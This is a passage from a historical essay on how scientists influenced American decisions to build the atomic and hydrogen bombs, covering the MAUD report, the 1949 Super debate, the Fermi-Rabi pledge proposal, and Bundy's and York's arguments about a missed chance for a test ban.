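The Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020) gives the usual version, that the letter led to the Manhattan Project. Herken also credits Szilard's use of Einstein's prestige with catching Roosevelt's attention. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) doubts that the letter's absence would have changed much. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, so he might have set up a similar committee without the letter, and the Manhattan Project may not have needed the committee.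 Wellerstein blames the government for some of the legend. After the war, it inserted the letter into many early copies of its official account of the project, and the support of a famous pacifist helped to justify the bomb.

### The British report

In the spring of 1940 the British government set up the MAUD Committee to study whether a nuclear weapon was possible. The committee built on the work of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain who had avoided a basic mistake about neutrons.

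Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can fuel a bomb. Physicists thought of using slow neutrons because these split it most readily, but a slow reaction would heat the uranium and push it apart before most of the nuclei had split, and the bomb would fizzle. The MAUD scientists concluded that a sufficiently pure mass of uranium-235 would also react with fast neutrons, which could split most of the nuclei in time. According to Ord, the Americans had not considered this approach in two years of work.

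Bush and Conant received a draft of the British report in July 1941. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history by F. G. Gosling, it arrived a few days after an American scientific review that had disappointed Bush. Briggs also had the report but filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He took the findings directly to Lawrence, and both men pressed the case in Washington.

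Conant's change of mind is the best evidence of the British work's influence. The Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him telling colleagues in September that he had argued with Bush for putting the uranium project "in wraps for the duration of the war". Now that they had shown him plans for a definite weapon, he said, the United States had to build it first. He had by then had access to the draft for about two months, so it may not have been enough on its own to convince him. Oliphant and Lawrence's lobbying probably mattered too.

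Bush met Roosevelt on October 9 without waiting for Arthur Compton's committee, which was still checking the British conclusions. Roosevelt approved the research project there. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, he told Bush to move as fast as he could, but not to go on to production without further permission. Roosevelt also said he could find the money.

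On November 6 Compton reported that between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would make a powerful bomb, and that separating enough of it would cost $50 million to $100 million. Bush sent the report to President Roosevelt on November 27. Roosevelt replied with a handwritten "OK" on January 19, 1942, six weeks after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. By then Bush had put engineers and programme chiefs to work.

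### What made the difference in 1941

Einstein's letter to Roosevelt at most put the bomb on the government's agenda, since Roosevelt gave the matter to a committee that accomplished little. There is stronger evidence that the British MAUD report influenced decisions. Conant wanted to shelve the project before he absorbed the British findings and to speed it up afterwards, and Bush acted on those findings before any American group had confirmed them. Wellerstein thinks that without this push the United States would probably not have had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945. Even a few months' delay would have ruled out the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

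Pearl Harbor is the obvious alternative explanation, since Roosevelt gave his "OK" after the attack. But the October meeting took place before it, and entering a war does not always help a project whose results are years away. The Soviet Union, for example, gave its nuclear work a much lower priority after Germany invaded in 1941, and Conant had at first advised the United States to do the same.

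It is harder to say which scientists were indispensable. Szilard's insight about chain reactions was not essential, because it became obvious to others once fission was discovered. The insight about fast neutrons was less obvious. Ord finds that the only other programme that definitely had it was the Soviet one, and that the Germans apparently did not. Someone in the United States might have reached it eventually, but Frisch and Peierls gave it to the Americans early enough to use in the war.

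Bush's contribution was his access to Roosevelt, which he used quickly. Roosevelt agreed at a single meeting, which suggests that he had been willing to support a bomb for some time but had lacked a credible person to tell him it would work. Bush and Conant were the ones who had needed persuading in 1941.

### The origin of the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb joins light ones and has no fixed upper limit on its power. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces the American idea of a hydrogen bomb to a lunch conversation between Teller and Fermi in early 1942. That summer Oppenheimer held a conference on the subject at Berkeley. The physicists there expected the atomic bomb to be so simple that they could give most of their attention to the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super.

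By February 1944, theorists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, feared that the fuel for the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, would lose heat too fast to ignite. The fuel was deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Adding tritium, a still heavier form, would lower the temperature required, but tritium was very hard to make. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, gave the Super a low priority for the rest of the war, though he let Teller spend most of the last year on it.

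The scientists nevertheless kept recommending work on thermonuclear weapons to Washington. Oppenheimer wrote in September 1944 that the government should pursue it promptly once peace came, and Fermi agreed in October. They and others also persuaded an official committee on postwar policy, which in December recommended developing the weapons. On June 16, 1945, the day it rejected a demonstration of the atomic bomb, the Scientific Panel sent the War Department a programme of future research that listed thermonuclear weapons first.

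As late as 1948 the military had not said it wanted a hydrogen bomb (the "Super"), and Galison and Bernstein think Truman had probably never had to consider the matter before September 1949. Teller recalled that only three senior physicists had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for eleven months in all. In August 1949 he put the Super last on his list of topics for a meeting at Los Alamos.

### The campaign of October 1949

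The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that month, and American officials learned of it in September. On October 5 Strauss sent his fellow atomic energy commissioners a memorandum calling for "a quantum jump", an effort on the Super as large as the one that had produced the atomic bomb. He also got the memorandum to Truman through the executive secretary of the National Security Council. Strauss was not a scientist, and he acted independently of the Berkeley group that was starting its own campaign.

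The physicist Luis Alvarez, the chemist Wendell Latimer and Lawrence had decided at Berkeley that the Super was the right answer to the Soviet test. Lawrence and Alvarez went to Los Alamos on October 7, where Teller and others told them that the bomb had a good chance of working if enough tritium could be obtained. On October 10 Lawrence and Alvarez had lunch in Washington with Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the programme for Congress. They told him that the Soviet Union was giving the Super top priority and might be ahead, and that for the first time they feared the United States could lose a war.

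The physicists' evidence was thin. They said that Pyotr Kapitsa, a leading Soviet physicist, was an authority on light elements, and that a country that could not match the American stock of atomic bombs had every reason to try for something bigger. A week later McMahon warned the Atomic Energy Commission that there was "reason to fear" that the Soviets had given the Super top priority. His letter followed the physicists' argument so closely that it is hard to doubt that they influenced him.

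The two men also visited the commissioners. David Lilienthal, the chairman, turned his chair round and looked out of the window. In mid-October Teller circulated a letter at Los Alamos warning that the American position would be "hopeless" if the Russians got a Super first.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not give a formal opinion until November 23, when they supported the hydrogen bomb. In mid-November the Pentagon's Robert LeBaron, whose committee linked the military to the Commission, admitted that its analysts had not thought deeply about how to use the bomb. Galison and Bernstein conclude that the hydrogen bomb "had its origin within the scientific community", and that the initial push came from neither industry nor the military.

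Scientists had invented the proposal for the Super and kept it alive, but by October 1949 they were not its only promoters. On October 21, a month before the Joint Chiefs gave their formal opinion, Oppenheimer was already complaining that they saw the Super as the answer to the Soviet bomb. In late September, Congress's Joint Committee had listed 23 possible ways to improve nuclear weapons, including an all-out effort on the Super.

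### Scientists who changed sides

Galison and Bernstein divide this history into five stages, rather than treating it as a fight between two fixed camps, with Teller and Lawrence for the bomb and Oppenheimer and Conant against it. They say the two-camp version comes from relying too much on the transcript of Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing.

| Period | What had changed | Where leading scientists stood |
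|---|---|---|
| 1942 to August 1945 | The wartime bomb project was under way | Oppenheimer, Fermi and Teller favoured the Super; Conant was uneasy |
| August 1945 to early 1947 | Hiroshima, and hopes for international control | Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton opposed it; Teller dissented |
| Early 1947 to August 1949 | The Baruch Plan had failed | Fermi urged modest work on it; Oppenheimer and Conant reluctantly agreed |
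| August 1949 to mid-1950 | The Soviet atomic test | Lawrence and Teller campaigned for it; Oppenheimer, Conant and Fermi opposed it |
| From mid-1950 | The Korean War, then a workable design in 1951 | Open opposition faded, and Fermi, Bethe and Isidor Rabi worked on the bomb |

Several scientists changed their positions on the hydrogen bomb, and Teller was the most consistent in supporting it. In September 1945 Compton wrote that the Scientific Panel, which included Lawrence, would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won with the bomb. By 1948 Compton was urging faster work on it, and a year later Lawrence was campaigning for it in Washington. Alvarez recalled that in October 1949 Rabi, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, congratulated him and Lawrence on getting back to work. By the end of that month Rabi had joined Fermi in calling the weapon evil.

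These reversals followed political events, so politics also influenced the scientists. The Soviet test that alarmed officials also led Lawrence to start lobbying, and the Korean War wore down Bethe's resistance as it strengthened the government's resolve. The reversals also reduced the opponents' authority. The GAC had endorsed slow work on the Super for more than two years before it advised against the weapon in October 1949. LeBaron could not understand why the same people were making such a fuss about speeding up a programme they had approved.

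### The claim that laboratories drove the arms race

York was the first director of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which Teller had lobbied for. He later held senior posts at the Pentagon and became a critic of the arms race. In his book *Race to Oblivion* (1970), excerpted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Wisdom of Herb York*, he wrote that the technological side of the race "has a life of its own, almost independent of policy and politics". He warned officials against "hard sell technologists" and their analyses.

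In York's account, a new missile defence gives the engineers who design offensive missiles a technical problem, which they usually solve with a more complex and more deadly missile. Each group is only doing its job, but the result is another step in the arms race. York also thought that American decisions had set the pace of most steps. In the preface to a later book, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011), he argued that the United States had sped up the race more than its own security required because it was richer and its scientists had more ideas.

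Zuckerman, in London, reached a similar conclusion. For example, according to the summary of GBH's *Interview with Solly Zuckerman, 1987* (1987), he believed that Livermore's work on nuclear-powered lasers had prompted Teller to approach Reagan about missile defence. He also blamed military and scientific circles, and their supporters in Congress, for the American refusal to accept a complete test ban. In line with this view, an article in The Spectator (1981) proposed a halt to all research and development on new warheads. If laboratories drive the arms race, governments have to stop the research, because they will find it hard to refuse a weapon once it is ready.

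The hydrogen bomb does not fit this theory well. Galison and Bernstein found that the laboratories, especially Los Alamos, had no powerful role in the 1949 debate. The director of Los Alamos favoured the bomb but worried that it would hurt other work, and the General Advisory Committee (GAC) had more influence in Washington. Individual physicists drove the campaign for the bomb. York's claim fits the later period better, when Livermore existed and had its own weapons to promote. Yet one of his Pentagon examples, six missile programmes where he thought three would do, came from rivalry between the armed services after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

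Others dispute the whole claim. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky (1981), in *Science, technology and the arms race*, thought the buildup continued because both superpowers used nuclear weapons mainly as political tools. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research group, rejects the idea that American programmes set off arms races and says that people who repeat it ignore the history. The institute's view challenges York's claim about who set the pace, but it does not settle whether laboratories or politicians were behind the American programmes.

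### Did officials already want the weapons?

If Panofsky is right, scientists who promoted weapons may have succeeded only because leaders already wanted what they proposed. Teller's career is a good test of this, because he made much the same proposal for years. He got very little from 1945 to the summer of 1949, but within weeks of the news of the Soviet test, senators and commissioners were repeating his arguments. Teller was no more persuasive than before, but officials had become frightened and were looking for a response.

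Rabi believed that the bomb's promoters had won by pressure. In Physics Today's *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, he says that he never forgave Truman for "buckling". Galison and Bernstein disagree, finding that Truman and his secretary of state, Dean Acheson, were "not swayed" by scientists on either side when they decided in favor of the bomb in January 1950. Truman was already inclined to approve it, worried about Congress and the public, and trusted Acheson.

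But officials can only choose weapons that someone has thought of. The promoters had invented the Super, kept work on it going through years of neglect, and helped make it the leading proposal on a list of 23. This was agenda-setting on a large scale, and Truman probably could not have made his decision without it. Whether it also counts as influence depends on what he would have done if Lawrence and Alvarez had stayed in California. Strauss and the Joint Committee were already interested, so he would probably have faced the same question a little later.

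The objection is weaker for 1941. Roosevelt was willing to spend money on a bomb, but his own scientific administrators doubted that one was practical, and he had no independent way to judge. A change in their technical opinion changed what the government did.

### Would rival programmes have forced the choice?

The other objection is that the United States would have had to build these weapons anyway, because its enemies were building them. Ord's comparison of the wartime programmes gives this little support in the case of the atomic bomb. All five major powers he examines tried to build one, but only the United States made the enormous industrial commitment required. Germany had a programme by 1939 but never came close to a bomb. Einstein later said he would not have "lifted a finger" had he known the Germans would fail.

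Officials' fear of a German bomb was what mattered, and it came largely from scientists. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls warned the British that no shelter would protect against such a weapon and that the best reply was to threaten to use one too. The rival programme that scientists imagined was therefore part of their advice, so historians cannot easily treat it as an alternative to scientists' influence when explaining the decisions.

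In 1949 the United States had a real rival, because the Soviet Union had just tested an atomic bomb. York's article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* sets out the promoters' argument that the Soviets were bound to build a hydrogen bomb eventually, and that if the United States did not build one, it would at best be choosing to become a second-class power. Even if they were right about that, Lawrence and Alvarez had no direct evidence of Soviet progress, and their claim that the United States might be behind was a guess.

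A rival can also make a weapon inevitable without determining when it is built. Teller himself wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, scientists could not prevent it and could only "retard its completion by some years".

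## The view that a chance to stop the hydrogen bomb was missed

The physicists who campaigned for the hydrogen bomb prevailed over its opponents in January 1950. McGeorge Bundy thought the worse failure was that nobody presented Truman with a proposal by Fermi and Rabi. In "The Missed Chance to Stop the H-Bomb", an essay in The New York Review of Books of May 1982, he argued that they had found a way to avoid the weapon without having to trust the Soviet Union. If Bundy is right, officials in 1949 never considered the most promising advice that scientists gave them, whereas in 1945 they had at least discussed a demonstration before rejecting it.

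### What the General Advisory Committee advised

At Strauss's request, the Atomic Energy Commission sent his call for an all-out effort on the Super to the GAC. The five commissioners had formal authority, but they almost always followed the committee's advice on scientific and technical questions. Eight of its nine members met in Washington on the last weekend of October 1949. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the bomb but could not conclude that the country should refuse it.

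Several members changed their minds during the month. On October 21 Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". According to Lilienthal's diary, which Galison and Bernstein quote, Conant was flatly against the bomb on the Saturday of the meeting, while Fermi thought the country had to explore it and could decide later whether to use it. Rabi expected the government to go ahead anyway. By Sunday all eight opposed an all-out effort. Bethe, DuBridge and Rabi all credited Conant with leading the opposition, and Oppenheimer said in 1957 that it had perhaps been a mistake to go along with him.

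The General Advisory Committee (1949) did not object to nuclear weapons in general. In the first part of its October 30 report, it asked for more fissionable material and for atomic bombs suited to the battlefield. It also strongly supported the "booster", an atomic bomb that burns a small amount of thermonuclear fuel to increase its power.

The second part dealt with the physics of the Super. The members could not tell from theory whether an atomic bomb would ignite the fuel, and they knew of no experiment short of a full test that would settle the question. They still gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once designers had solved the ignition problem, they could make the explosion larger just by adding deuterium, which was cheap. A bomb small enough for an aircraft might devastate hundreds of square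 miles, and a bomb carried by ship would have no technical limit on its power.

The committee could not tell whether the Super would destroy a given area more cheaply than atomic bombs. Lee DuBridge, a physicist on the committee, attempted the comparison in December. The area a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so 1,000 times the energy destroys only about 100 times the area. He thought 30 atomic bombs would work as well as one Super against any realistic target. Each Super would use material and reactor time that could produce eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, DuBridge estimated that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper than atomic bombs per square mile destroyed.

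All eight members hoped the world could avoid the weapon, and they agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong "at the present moment". They also asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement of policy, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise.

### The majority and the Fermi-Rabi proposal

Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the Super whatever the Soviet Union did. They feared that it might become a weapon of genocide, and that owning it would turn world opinion against the country. They argued that American work on the bomb would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that if the Soviets ever used it, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also saw "a unique opportunity of providing by example some limitations on the totality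 of war". Bundy found this the weakest part of their case, because neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for expecting Stalin to follow the example.

Fermi and Rabi recommended a milder policy, though in harsher language. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and wanted Truman to tell the world that it was wrong to begin developing it, while inviting other nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop or build such weapons. The American commitment would depend on the Soviet reply. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), an edited transcript of the 1954 security hearing, includes Fermi's testimony that he had wanted to "try to outlaw the thing before it was born".

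The pledge did not need inspectors because nobody could be sure a hydrogen bomb worked without exploding one. An explosion of that size throws radioactive debris high into the atmosphere, where winds carry it across borders. An American aircraft over the North Pacific had picked up such debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb, which was far smaller than a Super would be. Soviet physicists could have worked on a design in secret, but they could not have tested it without the United States finding out. Fermi and Rabi thought it "highly probable" that the United States could detect a test, and pointed out that it would still have its atomic bombs if another country cheated.

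Their pledge covered developing and building the weapon, but other countries could detect only a test. Bundy's 1982 version would have been easier to enforce. Under his "thermonuclear test ban", neither government would set off a thermonuclear explosion large enough to leave traces in the international atmosphere, but both could continue their theoretical studies. He thought one more discussion might have turned the pledge into a test ban. It would probably have taken longer, because the GAC wanted to test the booster, which also uses a thermonuclear reaction. Negotiators would have had to agree on how much thermonuclear fuel an atomic bomb could burn before it counted as a Super.

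Galison and Bernstein find another gap in the minority's reasoning. Fermi and Rabi made the American promise conditional, which implied that the United States would need the Super if the Soviets built one. Yet they agreed with the majority that atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation, so it is unclear why a Soviet Super should have changed the American position. Neither group addressed the difference in its few paragraphs.

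### From the Commission to the president

The commissioners split three to two on November 9. Lilienthal, the physicist Henry Smyth and Sumner Pike opposed the Super, while Strauss and Gordon Dean supported it. Strauss made his case to Smyth in three written questions. Smyth agreed that the Soviets could probably build the bomb and might well try. When Strauss asked whether the United States could then risk being without it, Smyth wrote, "I don't know". Of the three opponents, Smyth was closest to Fermi and Rabi's position, because he asked for new negotiations on international control and accepted that events might force the country to reconsider.

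In their report to Truman, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners said they could not finally resolve the question themselves, although they normally took full responsibility for new types of weapons after consulting the Department of Defense. They attached the GAC's advice as an appendix, so the Fermi-Rabi pledge may have reached the White House on paper, but there is no sign that anyone there discussed it.

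Truman then appointed a committee of three to advise him. Lilienthal opposed the bomb and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson wanted it, so Secretary of State Dean Acheson's opinion mattered most. The committee met on December 22, but Lilienthal and Johnson argued so bitterly that Acheson decided to deal with them separately.

Acheson sought out the bomb's opponents and talked with Conant and with Oppenheimer, a friend since their work together on the 1946 plan for international control. An associate remembered Acheson asking afterwards how anyone could "persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'". Oppenheimer left their talk expecting to lose and dropped his plan to appeal to Truman directly. Acheson's objection was a good one against the majority's position, but much weaker against the Fermi-Rabi proposal for a mutual pledge that the United States could monitor. Bundy found no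 evidence that Acheson ever studied that proposal.

The bomb's supporters were more active. Senator McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word brief in which he asked why it should be worse to burn 1,000 square miles with one Super than with 143 atomic bombs. But he also conceded part of the minority's case, writing that having the Super would not harm the country's moral position "provided that we offered to relinquish it" in return for an enforceable system of control.

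The Joint Chiefs of Staff had the most effect on Truman. They replied to the GAC in detail in a paper of January 13, 1950. They estimated that developing one weapon to find out whether it would work would cost $100 million to $200 million, and denied that they meant to destroy large cities as an end in itself. They did not ask for a crash programme, but they thought it "intolerable" that the Soviet Union might have the bomb when the United States did not. They also answered Conant and Oppenheimer by warning that "a unilateral decision" to abstain would not stop others from developing it. The Chiefs did not discuss an agreement binding both countries in the arguments that historians quote from the paper.

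By January 19 Truman had told Acheson that the Chiefs' paper made sense and that he wanted the committee's report soon because the press was beginning to discuss the bomb. Acheson had a draft prepared that recommended going ahead. To satisfy Johnson, he cut a paragraph that would have deferred the decision on producing the weapon, and to satisfy Lilienthal, he added a general review of military and diplomatic policy. Lilienthal hoped the review would delay the bomb, but it became NSC-68, the main official case for a large American military buildup.

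The three men took their two-page recommendation to Truman on January 31. The meeting lasted seven minutes, and Truman did not read the supporting analysis. When Lilienthal began to explain his misgivings, the president cut him short. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he replied that in that case "we have no choice". The assistant was not one of the three advisers, and Bundy thinks he probably heard the story from Acheson soon afterwards, so the exact words are second-hand. The exchange does fit what else historians know of Truman's reasoning.

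### Bundy's argument

Bundy thought Truman was right to build the Super if the only alternative was to give it up unilaterally. But he objected that "the issue as presented was too simple and sharp". In his view, Truman could have offered the Soviet Union a ban on thermonuclear tests and continued theoretical research while he waited for an answer. If Stalin had refused, the United States would have lost little, since nobody yet knew how to make the bomb.

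Bundy did not claim that a better inquiry would certainly have produced this proposal, that Stalin would have accepted it, or that a ban would have lasted. He was most interested in why nobody tried. He also had current policy in mind, and ended the essay with an appeal for a comprehensive test ban treaty.

Secrecy was one reason. Kennan, Acheson's senior adviser on the subject as head of policy planning, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. Fermi and Rabi obeyed the rules and did not press their idea outside the committee, and there is no record that anyone asked them to explain it further. Rabi later regretted that the GAC had left the lobbying to the hydrogen bomb's supporters. Truman also wanted to act before a public debate could begin, so he needed an answer in January, however poor the staff work was.

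The staff work was narrow. Officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the Commission kept to the concerns of their own agencies, but a monitored test ban required someone to combine physics and diplomacy. Truman's naval aide, Rear Admiral Robert Dennison, had suggested a working staff that included Kennan, Oppenheimer and Conant. Bundy suspected that someone had preferred a group that was easier to control, although his only evidence was the difference between Dennison's list and the people who did the work.

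Bundy also blamed what he called polarization. In his view, Oppenheimer was so disgusted by the lobbying of Lawrence, Teller and Strauss that he moved to total opposition and lost sight of the middle course. Bundy offered this explanation reluctantly, since Oppenheimer had become a friend. Galison and Bernstein's evidence suggests, more simply, that Conant persuaded Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer may also have made a political calculation. That autumn he warned Kennan that any plan less strict than the American proposal of 1946 would cause too much argument within the government to win approval in time. Bundy thought that Lilienthal distrusted Strauss too much to look for common ground within the Commission.

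Fear of the Soviet Union was behind all this, and Bundy considered it a stronger force than secrecy or poor staff work. The Berlin blockade was recent, the Communists had just won in China, and the administration now had more critics on the right than on the left. Truman and Acheson feared the Soviet Union, a familiar enemy, more than a bomb that did not yet exist.

The public was more open to negotiation than they supposed. Americans approved of Truman's announcement by 73 to 18 per cent, but in the same poll about half wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union before deciding whether to develop the bomb. In March, 68 per cent favoured trying for international control first, though more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail. Bundy complained that Acheson had treated opinion as fixed when a president could have tried to change it. These figures suggest that Truman could have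 made an offer without having to do much to persuade the public, although the polls do not show how Congress would have reacted.

Bundy criticized Truman most sharply, saying that he had failed in his duty to understand the problem by giving it to three advisers and waiting for their answer. According to Hoffmann's review in the New York Review of Books, Bundy wrote in *Danger and Survival* that Truman was "not an initiator but a chooser" who rarely looked beyond the options his advisers gave him. If that is correct, influence over which options reached the president mattered more under Truman than it would have under a more inquisitive president. Strauss understood this and made sure his proposal reached Truman, but Fermi and Rabi had nobody to do the same for theirs.

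### Could advice have changed Truman's decision?

Galison and Bernstein think the decision in January was "virtually inevitable", given Truman's leanings and his trust in Acheson. The opposition was also shrinking. On January 27 Smyth hinted to the Joint Committee that he might now support the Super, and Pike said he no longer knew what he thought. That left Lilienthal, the eight members of the GAC and some well-known physicists against the Joint Chiefs, the Defense Department and most of the congressional committee. Scientists in both camps believed they had made the critical difference, but Galison and Bernstein doubt either camp had.

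Their verdict is more compatible with Bundy's than it first appears. They explain why Truman chose to build the bomb rather than renounce it unilaterally, a choice Bundy agreed with. They also describe the Fermi-Rabi pledge as a middle way. They and Bundy disagree about how much would have changed if someone had explained the pledge to Truman. His single recorded question, whether the Russians could do it, suggests that he might have listened to a proposal that dealt with Soviet behaviour. But the officials around him could have replied, as Karl Compton had in a letter of November 9, that the Soviets could not be trusted and that abstaining without inspection was foolish. To answer Compton, someone would have had to show Truman how test detection worked.

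The judgment that scientists did not sway Truman also needs some qualification. He relied on the technical belief that the Soviets could build the bomb, and the GAC had made that belief more credible by rating the American chances of building it at better than even. The GAC majority had added that it was "by no means certain" the Russians would succeed within a decade, but this did not help their case with Truman, who wanted to know only whether the Russians could do it.

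The GAC probably affected the timing. If the committee had endorsed an all-out effort in October, the commissioners could have approved it on their own authority, as they usually did with new weapons, or sent Truman a united recommendation. Its opposition instead set off three months of argument. This counts as influence, but the delay had little practical effect because the designers did not find a workable approach until early 1951.

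In *The H-Bomb Decision: How to Decide Without Actually Choosing*, the political scientist Schilling (1961) questioned whether Truman had really made a choice in January. He interpreted the order as a minimal step that avoided a break with any of the president's advisers and postponed the larger questions. The details partly support him. The committee recommended going at least as far as a test, and Truman announced only that the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

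But Truman soon settled the questions. The day after the announcement, he learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. On March 10, before anyone knew whether hydrogen bombs would work, he secretly approved preparations to produce them. Galison and Bernstein attribute this second order in part to the Fuchs case and a new, pessimistic study of what atomic bombing could achieve. By then scientists' arguments against the bomb had even less chance of succeeding.

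Schilling's interpretation supports Bundy's argument in one respect. If Truman had committed the country only to finding out whether the bomb was possible, he could still have proposed a ban at any time before the first test, which was nearly three years away.

### Bush's attempt in 1952

Vannevar Bush tried to use that time. In the spring of 1952, Acheson convened a panel to study long-term prospects for arms control. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) for May 6 list Bush, Oppenheimer and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA, among the panel's five members. Bundy was its executive secretary, so he knew the episode firsthand.

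Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had by then found a promising design, and the government had scheduled a full-scale test for the autumn. The panel went beyond what Acheson expected and tried to stop the test. Its members argued that neither country could develop the bomb without testing, and that the United States would be safer if neither had it. They thought an agreement had to come before the test, because a successful one would show Soviet leaders that the weapon was possible and give them a strong reason to catch up.

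Bundy gave most of the credit to Bush, who he thought was the only person after Fermi and Rabi to see the importance of the first test and act on it. Bush kept to the secrecy rules and argued his case in private, reaching Acheson but not Truman. Acheson would not try to change the plan, and Bundy thought Acheson was almost surely right that it had too much technical and political momentum to stop.

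Galison and Bernstein, drawing on Bernstein's earlier study of the hydrogen bomb decisions, tell much the same story but emphasise what officials wanted. The panel found no support in Washington because Acheson and military leaders welcomed the strategic and political power they expected from the bomb. Even Smyth, who had voted against the Super in 1949, was now making notes on how to exploit the test for psychological effect.

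Accounts differ on whether Truman tried to postpone the test until after the presidential election. Bundy wrote that he refused to because he did not want politics to affect national security. According to Galison and Bernstein, he did try, but gave up when advisers at the Atomic Energy Commission said that even a short delay would be too wasteful. If Galison and Bernstein are right, Truman was willing to consider a different date but his technical advisers resisted a delay of days, and a delay of months for negotiations with Stalin would have met much stronger resistance.

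Bush's failure counts against Bundy's explanation of 1949. Bush had a clear proposal, colleagues who supported it and a hearing from the secretary of state, which was more than Fermi and Rabi had, but he still failed. Bundy could reply that a ban in 1952 would have meant giving up a device that was almost ready, rather than a weapon that nobody yet knew how to build. That is a fair reply, but in both years Acheson and the Joint Chiefs thought the country would be better off with the bomb, and a better-informed Truman would still have had to overrule them.

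### York's alternative histories

Strauss believed the United States had started just in time. He wrote that if it had waited for a Soviet test, it might never have had the chance to catch up. York tested this claim in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* by comparing the actual tests with two imagined histories. In both, Truman follows the GAC's advice in January 1950, giving up the Super and improving American atomic bombs, while Stalin goes ahead with his own hydrogen bomb anyway.

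The comparison depends on York's definition of a superbomb as a weapon in which a fairly small fission explosion ignites a fusion explosion of any size. The bomb the Soviets tested in August 1953 did not meet that definition. It used some thermonuclear fuel, but its yield was a few hundred kilotons (a kiloton equals 1,000 tons of TNT). The United States had already exploded a 500-kiloton bomb, code-named King, that used fission alone.

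| Event | What happened | York's worst plausible case | York's most probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 500-kiloton fission bomb | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| Soviet bomb with some thermonuclear fuel | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American superbomb test | November 1952, 10 megatons | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
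| First Soviet superbomb test | November 1955, a few megatons | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 |

York assumed that the Soviet test of 1953 would have alarmed Washington into a crash programme. By then the Americans would have had faster computers than in 1950 and experimental results from the booster, so he thought they would have needed no more time than they actually took, and perhaps less. Even in his worst plausible case, the two countries would have reached the superbomb within months of each other. Building a large stock of weapons after a first test takes several years, and in the meantime the United States had more factories and far more atomic bombs to rely on.

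In the case York considered most probable, the Soviets would have needed some years more without the example of Mike, the first American superbomb test. Mike had shown them that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues about how it worked.

York's dates for the American programme are uncertain because they depend on when scientists would have found the key idea. Teller and Ulam had it in early 1951, while scientists were calculating how an experiment would perform that was part of the response to the Soviet atomic bomb. In a history written in 1952, Bethe called the discovery the result of "a series of accidents" and said that nobody could have predicted when it would come. Teller thought that it had followed naturally from earlier work. If Teller was right, an American programme that started late would have found the idea roughly when York supposed, but if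 Bethe was right, it might have taken years longer. Bethe had opposed the Super and Teller had promoted it, yet Bethe's account makes waiting look riskier.

Bundy accepted York's technical argument and called Strauss's claim "almost surely nonsense", but he thought York had underestimated the politics. In August 1953 the Soviet government announced that it had exploded a hydrogen bomb. In York's alternative histories, an American president who had refused to build one would have had to explain that the Soviet bomb was no larger than King and did not really count as a hydrogen bomb, which would have reassured few voters or senators.

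York's calculation therefore supports Fermi and Rabi better than it supports the majority whose advice he was testing. With a pledge in place, a Soviet test would have publicly broken an agreement, and the president could have responded by starting an American programme. York had shown that the country could probably have waited until then safely.

### Would Stalin have agreed?

Bundy had little evidence about Soviet intentions, but he found no sign that Stalin hesitated over the hydrogen bomb. Soviet scientists knew of the possibility from their own work, from Fuchs and from American public statements, and by Soviet accounts they moved quickly after their atomic test of August 1949. York dates the start of high-priority programmes in both countries to late 1949 or early 1950. The Soviet effort was therefore not simply a response to Truman's announcement, and it would probably have continued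 even if the United States had renounced the bomb.

A negotiated ban might have had a better chance than unilateral American restraint. A test ban would have avoided much of what the Soviet Union had rejected in the 1946 plan, because it required no inspectors on Soviet soil and no international authority. The Soviets had also wanted their own atomic bomb before they accepted controls, and by then they had one. But a ban on the hydrogen bomb would have preserved a large American lead in atomic bombs. The GAC was recommending that the United States widen that lead, and Fermi and Rabi expected to rely on it if the pledge failed. Stalin might well have seen the offer as a way to keep the Soviet Union behind.

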